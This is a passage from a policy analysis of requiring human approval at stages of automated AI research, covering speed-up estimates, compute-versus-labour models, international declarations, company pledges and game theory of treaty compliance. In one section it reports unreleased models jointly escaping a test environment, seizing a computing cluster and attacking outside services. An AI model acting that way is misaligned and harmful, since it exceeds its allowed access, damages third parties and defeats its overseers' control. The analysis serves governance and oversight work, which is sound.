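| 36 times | 5 | 7 | 29% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 6 | 33% |

The two-week approval lowers the maximum total speed-up from tenfold to about 6.7 times (40/6). It reduces the pace by at most a third, however fast the machines become.

If AI also took over the last four weeks, the loss of pace would no longer be limited to a third. Human approval would eventually be the only step that took any noticeable time. Whether the rule reduces the pace by a third or by nearly all of it depends on whether some research work will stay with people, the question that divided the Georgetown workshop.

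### What AI help is worth at Anthropic

The best public estimate of how much AI already speeds up a frontier developer comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

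The public evidence is mainly a benchmark trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, according to Bot Mutiny, these scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found other evidence more informative but could not publish most of it.

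METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Taking that away leaves a pace of 1.2, which is a loss of 40%. For a new rate of *x*, the loss is

0.8 × (*x* − 1)/*x*

| New rate, compared with the old | Basis | Pace lost without AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | A low figure that would not have surprised METR | 18% |
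| 1.4 | Benchmark trend across all developers' models | 23% |
| 2 | METR's central judgement | 40% |
| 3 | A high figure that would not have surprised METR | 53% |

The 80% could also be AI's share of a multiplicative speedup rather than an additive one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and losing it would cut the pace by 43%, close to the 40% from the additive reading. The size of the share matters more. METR's looser wording was that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, which at a doubled pace implies only that losing AI would cut the pace by more than 25%.

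METR's baseline is a bigger problem for the calculation. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so Anthropic's engineers were already using AI heavily for the last eight months of the "old" period. The 40% therefore estimates what Anthropic would lose by going back to the AI help it had then. It would lose more by giving up all AI help, but METR's figures cannot show how much more.

A human checkpoint rule would not take AI help away, so the 40% figure is useful mainly for comparison. By the delay formula, approvals slow the pace by 40% when *W* is two-thirds of *M*. For a laboratory that takes 16 weeks per generation, approvals would have to add nearly 11 weeks of waiting to cancel the speed AI has added since October 2025. Three well-staffed reviews should take much less time. METR gave no separate figures for the stages of model training, so outsiders cannot yet work out whether a checkpoint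 on methods would slow Anthropic more than one on large runs.

### Whether the acceleration is real

The estimate has attracted serious objections. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, offers another explanation for the benchmark trend. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's faster gains to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

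If that is right, a laboratory could lose its AI agents and keep most of the new pace. METR's account allows for this possibility, since METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible.

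Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks contain problems whose answers a computer can check, which companies now train their models to solve, so progress on them may not carry over to research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested research more directly by asking agents to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

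That result is evidence against full automation, as is METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But a large speed-up is still possible, because a researcher who has an idea and gets agents to test it the same afternoon works much faster than before.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have also changed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. Any estimate of the checkpoints' effect that negotiators wrote into a treaty's impact study would probably be out of date by the signing.

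### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google, a second developer, has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Yet by the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief was crediting recursive self-improvement with the recovery of the Gemini models, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

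The chief almost certainly did not mean the term in its strict sense, which applies only when humans have little or no involvement. If the chief meant that AI now helps a good deal with building the next model, both accounts could be true, because speeding up some parts of the process does not speed up the whole until the slow parts catch up.

The incentives behind the two statements also differed. Under the company's own framework, a finding of large acceleration in the safety report could require expensive precautions. The chief was speaking a few months after SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, had declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, so he had good reason to describe its research as fast. Neither statement is a good basis for estimating how much approvals would slow Google.

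### Does compute or labour set the pace?

Researchers improve algorithms by having ideas and testing them on chips. Human checkpoints mostly delay the people and agents who have the ideas. This delay slows progress only a little if a laboratory already has enough good ideas waiting to be tested to keep its chips busy, but much more if the chips often sit idle until someone writes the next experiment.

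Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a model in which labour matters a great deal. It treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If better algorithms alone double the total rate of progress, their own growth has to increase by a factor of

2 + (growth from compute)/(growth from algorithms)

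Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which implies that compute had been contributing 50% to 100% as much growth as algorithms. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

The next step concerns how laboratories find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that the pace of discovery follows

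pace = √(labour × compute)

With compute fixed, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a gain in labour of perhaps ten times. That is close to the result of informal emoji polls on Slack, in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

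The polls are weak evidence, and other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code means its researchers must be more than twice as productive. That argument assumes each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

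People who think compute is the limit would object to the square root. It lets a laboratory make up for any shortage of chips by adding enough labour, whereas in their view labour and compute are complements, like cooks and ovens. A simple version with equal weights is

pace = 2/(1/labour + 1/compute)

If compute stays at 1, this pace can never pass 2, even with unlimited labour. At the opposite extreme, labour and compute are perfect substitutes, and the pace is their average. The table gives the pace under each assumption for a laboratory whose AI agents have multiplied its labour by ten, and for the same laboratory if approvals halve that labour.

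| Assumption | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 5 times | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.82 | 1.67 | 8% |
| Cotra's square root | 3.16 | 2.24 | 29% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 3 | 45% |

The same interruption sets research back five or six times as much if labour can replace compute as it does if the two are complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found that limited data on past research could support either view.

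METR's findings suggest that labour explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than compute does. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

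These findings are less conclusive than they look. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work, so METR could not report whether capability research had been getting a larger share. Staff also now try far more ideas and need more chips to test them, so a laboratory that was recently short of labour could be short of compute by next year.

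Negotiators can partly avoid the dispute by choosing what each approval holds up. Requiring approval for a new training method delays an idea while the chips do other work, which slows research little if compute is the limit. Requiring approval for a large run can leave the chips idle, which slows research more when compute is scarce. A cluster of 100,000 chips left idle for two weeks loses 33.6 million chip-hours, 12 times what DeepSeek reported using to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer could avoid most of this loss by applying before the chips are free, or by using them to serve customers in the meantime.

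Whether compute or labour limits research also affects the danger from cheats. If compute is the limit, approvals slow research only a little, and a covert project with few chips is slow, as in the catch-up model. If labour is the limit, approvals slow research much more and the same project is fast, so a human checkpoint rule would cause the most delay when it is easiest to undermine.

### Slowing down alone

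A laboratory that accepts approvals while its rivals do not will lose its competitive position, and the leading AI companies are close enough for this to happen quickly. On nostalgebraist's reading of the benchmarks, Anthropic overtook OpenAI after its trend steepened in late 2025, and its pace since then has been only somewhat faster than OpenAI's. A company that volunteered for long reviews could expect its domestic competitors to overtake it too. A national law would solve that problem by binding all domestic companies, but it would not bind foreign rivals.

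The reasoning behind the catch-up model gives a rough idea of the international cost. A foreign rival that keeps working at the full pace gains *W*/(*M* + *W*) of a month on the slowed leader every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* × (*M* + *W*)/*W* months

Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months. If American laboratories waited two weeks for approval in each generation, that lead would last four and a half years with 16 weeks of work per generation, but only one year with two weeks of work. By the same formula, approvals could take at most a little over five weeks for every 16 weeks of work if a six-month lead is to last two years. With a 12-month lead, they could take up to 16 weeks.

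This gives countries that want human checkpoints a reason to care about chip exports as well. IFP recommends that the United States close gaps in its chip controls and extend its lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks of automated research. To slow a rival's research, the controls have to cover the chips it rents abroad as well as those it imports.

IFP also wants the government to help companies counter distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation shortens the lead, but a laboratory that only copied could never overtake the leader and would slow down whenever the leader did. The formula therefore overstates the disadvantage of acting alone against a rival that relies on copying, but it is about right for a rival that does its own research and uses distillation only to catch up.

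### Slowing down together

If every leading developer slows by a ninth, their relative positions stay the same, and the remaining downside is that useful things arrive later. A medical model that would have taken two years takes two years and three months. IFP counts faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits at stake, so the delay matters, but it is much easier to bear than losing a race.

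The same wait slows a faster developer proportionally more. If the leader needs four weeks per generation and a follower needs eight, a two-week approval period for each generation reduces the leader's pace by 33% and the follower's by 20%. The leader goes from being twice as fast as the follower to 1.67 times as fast. An American government might well call such a rule unfair, even though the treaty would set the same terms for both sides.

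A fixed minimum wait seems safer than one set as a share of the time each generation takes. A share, such as a quarter, would keep the ratio constant, but a laboratory that produced a generation every two weeks would give its reviewers three and a half days, when its models were changing fastest. A fixed minimum gives reviewers enough time but narrows the leader's advantage, so the leader could ask for something in return, such as stricter limits on undeclared chips.

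### What the delay could buy

Some approvals would save time. If reviewers have a probability *q* of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the developer *F* weeks, an approval pays for itself when

*q* × *F* > *W*

When a serious fault means repeating a 16-week generation, a two-week approval breaks even on time if it catches one such fault in every eight generations. If automation shortens a generation to two weeks, the approval would have to catch one every time, because repeating the work takes no longer than the review. Automation therefore makes mistakes quicker to repair, which weakens the developer's business case for careful review.

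An AI company's mistakes can still harm others. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A human checkpoint before internal use would have covered those models, though a reviewer might still have approved them. Ginns and colleagues tried their own design, in which approvals are one of several layers, on five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments. It stopped three before they took effect.

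Losing public trust could also set research back, though this is harder to measure. IFP warns that if automated research causes visible harm, voters may demand badly designed measures, and gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. An approval rule that slows research by a ninth takes nine years to lose as much progress as a one-year halt. It would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of such a halt by about 11 percentage points a year. That is a large reduction to expect from reviews alone, unless another incident like the one in July has already made a halt likely.

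## What governments and companies have offered so far

Between June and November 2026, governments, AI companies and company staff all made public statements about the pace of automated AI research. None would require a laboratory to stop work until a person approved continuing. But treaty drafters can use the wording to see which parts of a human checkpoint these parties already accept in principle.

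### The call from Norway and Finland

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he had initiated with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The leaders who signed it declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That statement does not oblige anyone to act, but three requests follow it.

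| Who would act | What the leaders ask for | What a binding human checkpoint would add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | A person who must approve the results before the model does any work |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | A standard that covers research as well as finished models |
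| UN member states | To "explore creating an international institution" | A right of entry for inspectors and a list of decisions for them to check |

The institution would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A treaty on human checkpoints would need that verification. But crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, and the laboratory could keep working in the meantime. The leaders give no thresholds and set no limit on AI research automation. "Pre-deployment" is also ambiguous. A developer could take it to mean before release to customers, which would exclude the use of a new model inside the company.

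Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the call at its launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open for others to join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) puts the figure for that week at more than 27 heads of state and government.

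On 22 September the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories. The leading American and Chinese AI companies were therefore subject to governments that had not signed.

### Shutdown switches in Paris

Seven weeks later Britain, France and Japan did sign a declaration, this time alongside companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone as signatories. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An early report, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), listed only six countries but included a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,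 took part in the discussions.

The developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for switching off the models they control, even while a model is still in training or only the company's own staff are using it. Of all the joint statements in 2026, this comes closest to a human checkpoint, because it covers the stages at which a successor model is built and first put to work. But the work continues until someone intervenes, as it does under the oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face only after the attack, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The declaration also leaves open who may shut a model down, what would oblige them to do so, and who decides when work can resume.

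A potentially more useful promise is the signatories' commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life. If a national authority adopted a standard requiring a signature before every large training run, these companies would already have promised to follow it. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the authority would presumably be American, so the promise means little for human checkpoints until the US government sets such a standard.

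Other parts of the declaration are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help. Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement and contains no shared limits on risk. The objection seems fair, because a company could install a shutdown switch, publish its test results and report its incidents while still letting its agents train a successor model without human approval.

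The next attempt may come through the G20. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to bring international AI standards to the group in 2027. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway also agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including its international governance (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

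### Washington and Beijing

The American government has already forced AI companies to withhold models. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Officials decided when these pauses ended, but the pauses applied to finished models, not to research. The administration also followed few published rules, and no other country had made a matching commitment.

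They also seem inconsistent with the administration's stated policy. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes an executive order from early June in which the White House preferred voluntary partnerships with companies to mandatory advance clearance.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved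 in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The phrase "always under human control" could cover AI research if both governments chose to interpret it that way, but a government could argue that its laboratories already comply because their managers can switch the agents off. The reported agreement on military decisions concerns how states use AI, not how laboratories build it. Still, negotiators could use the dialogue to raise a narrower proposal, such as the governments telling each other who approved each very large training run.

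The Fudan analysis shows how the idea of slowing down looked to some Chinese scholars in June. It is university commentary, not government policy. It accepts that a pause would need both the United States and China, and then gives several reasons to doubt that one would work:

- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and some of the leading American firms are moving into classified work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.
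- Models change within weeks or months, so the technology would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

Secrecy is the most serious objection to human checkpoints. The Pentagon agreements concern the use of AI, not research, but a Chinese inspector could not follow a model onto a classified network to check whether it was helping to build its successor. The other two objections are better arguments against a pause than against human checkpoints. A signature requirement does not depend on which training method is current, though the list of decisions it covers would need updating. A compute threshold would deliberately exempt most start-ups and universities.

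### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has made the most explicit offer, but it is conditional. In its June report, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* points out that Anthropic did not promise to act alone.

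If every leading company made the same promise, they could all keep it without slowing down, since each would be waiting for the others. The offer would take effect only once somebody could verify what the others were doing, and Anthropic has said it will help build the systems for that. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists what else a pause would need, including rules for triggering and lifting it and someone to oversee it. A human checkpoint rule would also need an overseer, but it could apply from the first day without a trigger.

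Anthropic had loosened its rules before it made this offer. Its revised safety policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but Fortune (2026) judged that the policy leaves it significantly less constrained than before.

In the same week as Anthropic's report, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as Daily Sabah reported. It wanted democratic governments to set the rules. That principle would allow a law mandating human checkpoints but doesn't require one.

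A few days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out a plan for OpenAI in *Built for broad benefit*. The plan rejects automating everything and presents AI as a way to help people make better decisions. But one of its three main aims is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Daily Sabah reported this as a prediction that recursive self-improvement would arrive by then. That is a stronger claim, because AI could do most of the research while people still chose its direction. Refusing to automate everything also doesn't settle which research decisions people would keep.

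By September Pachocki had gone further, calling the race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favouring both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might make every AI company move at a more considered pace, according to Fortune (2026). He also thinks more powerful AI will be needed to make future AI safe, which is a reason to continue research under supervision instead of halting it. Amodei has called for legal speed limits, so senior figures at two of the leading companies now favour binding rules on pace. Neither has committed his company to wait for approval before such rules exist.

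OpenAI's safety policy commits the company to halt development if a model reaches "critical", the highest level of risk. After the July attack, several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might have reached that level. By the end of the month, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. A company can leave that question open if it decides for itself when its commitment applies, but not if a rule requires a signature for every new model.

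Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that the two companies' chief executives, Amodei and Altman, also suggested in September that outside inspectors work on site to test the safety of their systems. Both companies have since agreed to admit evaluators, but these evaluators have no authority to delay a training run.

### What the staff asked for

In July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Clark later put the number at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

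The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will soon improve faster than people can understand or control. They think society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

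The signatories ask for tools and do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". The signatories do not promise to do anything themselves, and they do not mention human approval. A verified human checkpoint would still fit their description of the tools, since governments could lengthen or shorten reviews as risks changed. According to Nolan, experts think the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. If so, human checkpoints should appeal to the laboratories more than another voluntary promise.

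### The case for limits now

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, thinks governments have waited too long to act. In a speech in Geneva on 7 September, he said he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk to humanity. He called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI, Reuters (2026) reported. He asked "where is the action?" and argued that delay benefits only the large technology companies and those around them, according to Katanich (2026). The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on international red lines. Later that month he asked for limits on recursive self-improvement.

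AI Safety Connect, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society took up that request in a joint statement on 24 September. They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. In their view, a limit on self-improvement would protect every other safeguard by giving legislators, courts and inspectors time to act. Companies set, measure and judge their own limits. The three organisations want governments to open negotiations at once and turn these limits into a common, independently verified threshold. They also want an independent authority to enforce the rules, including for models used internally, and auditors who choose what to test and publish what they find.

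The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants states to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately. In parallel, it wants states to invest in hardware verification so that a later agreement can include both the United States and China. Brakel, the institute's policy director, called the proposals for inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps", but warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return. His colleague Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions.

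A good reason to act early is that limiting research too late could do far more harm than limiting it unnecessarily. An unnecessary limit delays useful models, perhaps by a few months, and governments can lift it, but a limit imposed after people have lost control of the research may be useless. Governments can also start with domestic companies without waiting for foreign inspectors or new chips.

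The word "limit" is the weak point, because under the strict definitions nobody has reached recursive self-improvement yet, and a rule against using it could leave all of today's research untouched. A common threshold would have to start earlier, and the companies' existing thresholds differ too much for governments to merge them. Waiting until self-improvement is safe would also require someone to decide when it is. Human checkpoints would give the limit a definite meaning. AI could continue doing research, but people would decide on new training methods, large training runs and successor models. Some campaigners would probably find that too weak, since reviewers could approve everything.

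### The case against waiting for a treaty

Other critics think an international limit is out of reach and that campaigning for one wastes time. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued in June that states and companies would not want to expose their most advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors. It added that every state would have a strong reason to leave a moratorium if leadership in AI brings the military and business advantages that people claim. Even if breaches were reliably detected, it argued, complying states could not make a large, unwilling government stop. A working moratorium would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide", which the organisation considers a danger in itself.

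The enforcement argument is the hardest to answer because even with perfect verification, no inspector can make the United States or China switch off a data centre. The surveillance argument is less convincing against a rule that covers only the largest laboratories and mostly involves checking their records.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also expects no moratorium, so its design for human signatures could work under one country's law. Domestic rules are attractive because a government can start with the laboratories it already controls, and its courts can punish companies that ignore the rules. A treaty could come later and use the same approvals if the national rules produced records that a foreign inspector could check, such as fingerprints of the approved files. Requiring these records from the start would be much easier than adding them later.

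### Doubts about the danger and the motives

Some researchers do not accept that AI is close to building its own successors. According to Fudan University, the AI specialist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerns faster programming tools that people supervise, which he considers fundamentally different from a system that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that physical constraints and the time real-world processes take will hold back self-improvement, and that today's language models do not understand the physical world.

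Even people who take the risk seriously see some evidence for the doubters' view. In May, Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. In the summer experiment, agents attempted the research behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts, giving one the lowest grade, "Strong Reject". Clark called the result "a somewhat bearish signal on short recursive self-improvement timelines".

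If Marcus is right, a human checkpoint rule would be fairly easy to follow, because people already make the decisions it covers and would mainly have to record them and wait for a review. It would also protect against very little. Skeptics can reasonably object to building an international inspection system for a danger that may be decades away, particularly if foreign inspectors might learn commercial secrets.

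Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It published its report on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, accused the company of seeking rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted to keep the market as it is or slow its rivals down. Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". The analyst Rob Enderle thought the reported productivity gains were probably real, but told SiliconANGLE that the company was promoting its progress towards self-improvement to impress investors.

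The timing makes suspicion reasonable, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Motives matter more in designing the rules. If even small developers needed a panel of reviewers, the largest companies could afford one and their smaller competitors could not, much as Sacks fears. A rule that applied only above a very high level of compute would impose costs on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, so their support for it would be better evidence of sincerity than a general call for a pause.

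Others put competition with China first. Enderle argues that without strict verification and the cooperation of countries such as China, rivals would ignore a pause and take the lead. This is a strong argument against long reviews in the United States alone, which could erase its lead of about six months, but a much weaker one against a verified duty that binds both countries. Anthropic's offer depends on the same condition. The remaining disagreement is over whether Washington should help build the verification before it knows whether Beijing will accept it, as the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have asked it to do.

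## Why states might comply or defect

Even if inspectors could check every approval, two rival governments would each still have to choose whether to keep a human checkpoint rule. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. If states are in the same position, each would want to break the rule whatever the other did. Other writers think the race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the rule as long as the other does.

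### How one belief changes the game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the prisoner's dilemma for a complete pause in AI development. The stakes would be smaller under a rule that only slows research, but the choice has the same structure.

A country gets 1 point for surviving, plus 4 if it alone gains strategic control, or an average of 2 if both countries compete for it. Racing subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out any points gained, but the deductions still apply. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The last column changes only the believed risk when one country races alone, from 20% to 40%.

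| What the two states do | This state's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | This state's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This state breaks it, the rival keeps it | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both break it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This state keeps it, the rival breaks it | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores higher by breaking the rule whether its rival keeps it (3.2 against 2.5) or breaks it (1.0 against 0.6). Both states therefore break it and get 1.0 each, though each would get 2.5 if both kept it. In the assurance game, a state does better by keeping the rule if its rival keeps it too. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of racing alone passes 34%.

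Gan chose the values for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of how much a government values survival or control. A simpler model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, needs only one such value. If losing control of AI is *d* times as bad as winning is good, racing alone becomes a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe passes

1 / (1 + *d*)

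When a state's rival has stopped, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to give the state reason to stop too if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because the state can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

A more valuable lead, by contrast, makes cheating more tempting. In the assurance game above, the temptation returns if the value of sole control rises from 4 points to more than 6. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the temptation depends on who is ahead. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measures the loss from catastrophe against a safe win worth 1. If the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins, the paper's formulas imply that two equal rivals would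 each keep a mutual pause if the loss were at least 1.6. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would keep it at almost any loss above zero, but the follower would do so only at 3.1 or more.

In this model, China would be harder to persuade than the United States while its laboratories are behind. If the loser of a safe race still got 30% of the winner's benefits, the follower's figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.9. A credible American promise to share the gains from AI might therefore do more to persuade China than further warnings about the danger.

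*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion by assuming that states have a different aim. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. Because the formula has no term for catastrophe, no amount of danger could change the result. That seems too strong, since governments also care about surviving. But even a government that cared only about its relative position could accept a rule that held both sides back equally, if it could be sure the other side was not cheating.

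### What verification changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to make cheating unprofitable. A cheat gets 3.2 if nobody notices, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

That threshold is fairly low. The hypothetical covert project with a 5% chance of exposure each month would have a 34% chance of being discovered in its first eight months, which is just enough to meet it.

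But with a 32% chance of detection, about two in three attempts at cheating would still succeed. A government that would tolerate only one in ten succeeding would need six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, that is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

Detection also deters cheating only if the other side would respond. In the table it would, because responding scores 1.0 and waiting scores 0.6. But when Gan raises the risk of losing control in a race to about 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join one, so the follower could cheat openly. Fear of losing control therefore helps an agreement only up to a point. Human checkpoints would make a milder response possible, since the state that was cheated could shorten its own reviews without abandoning them.

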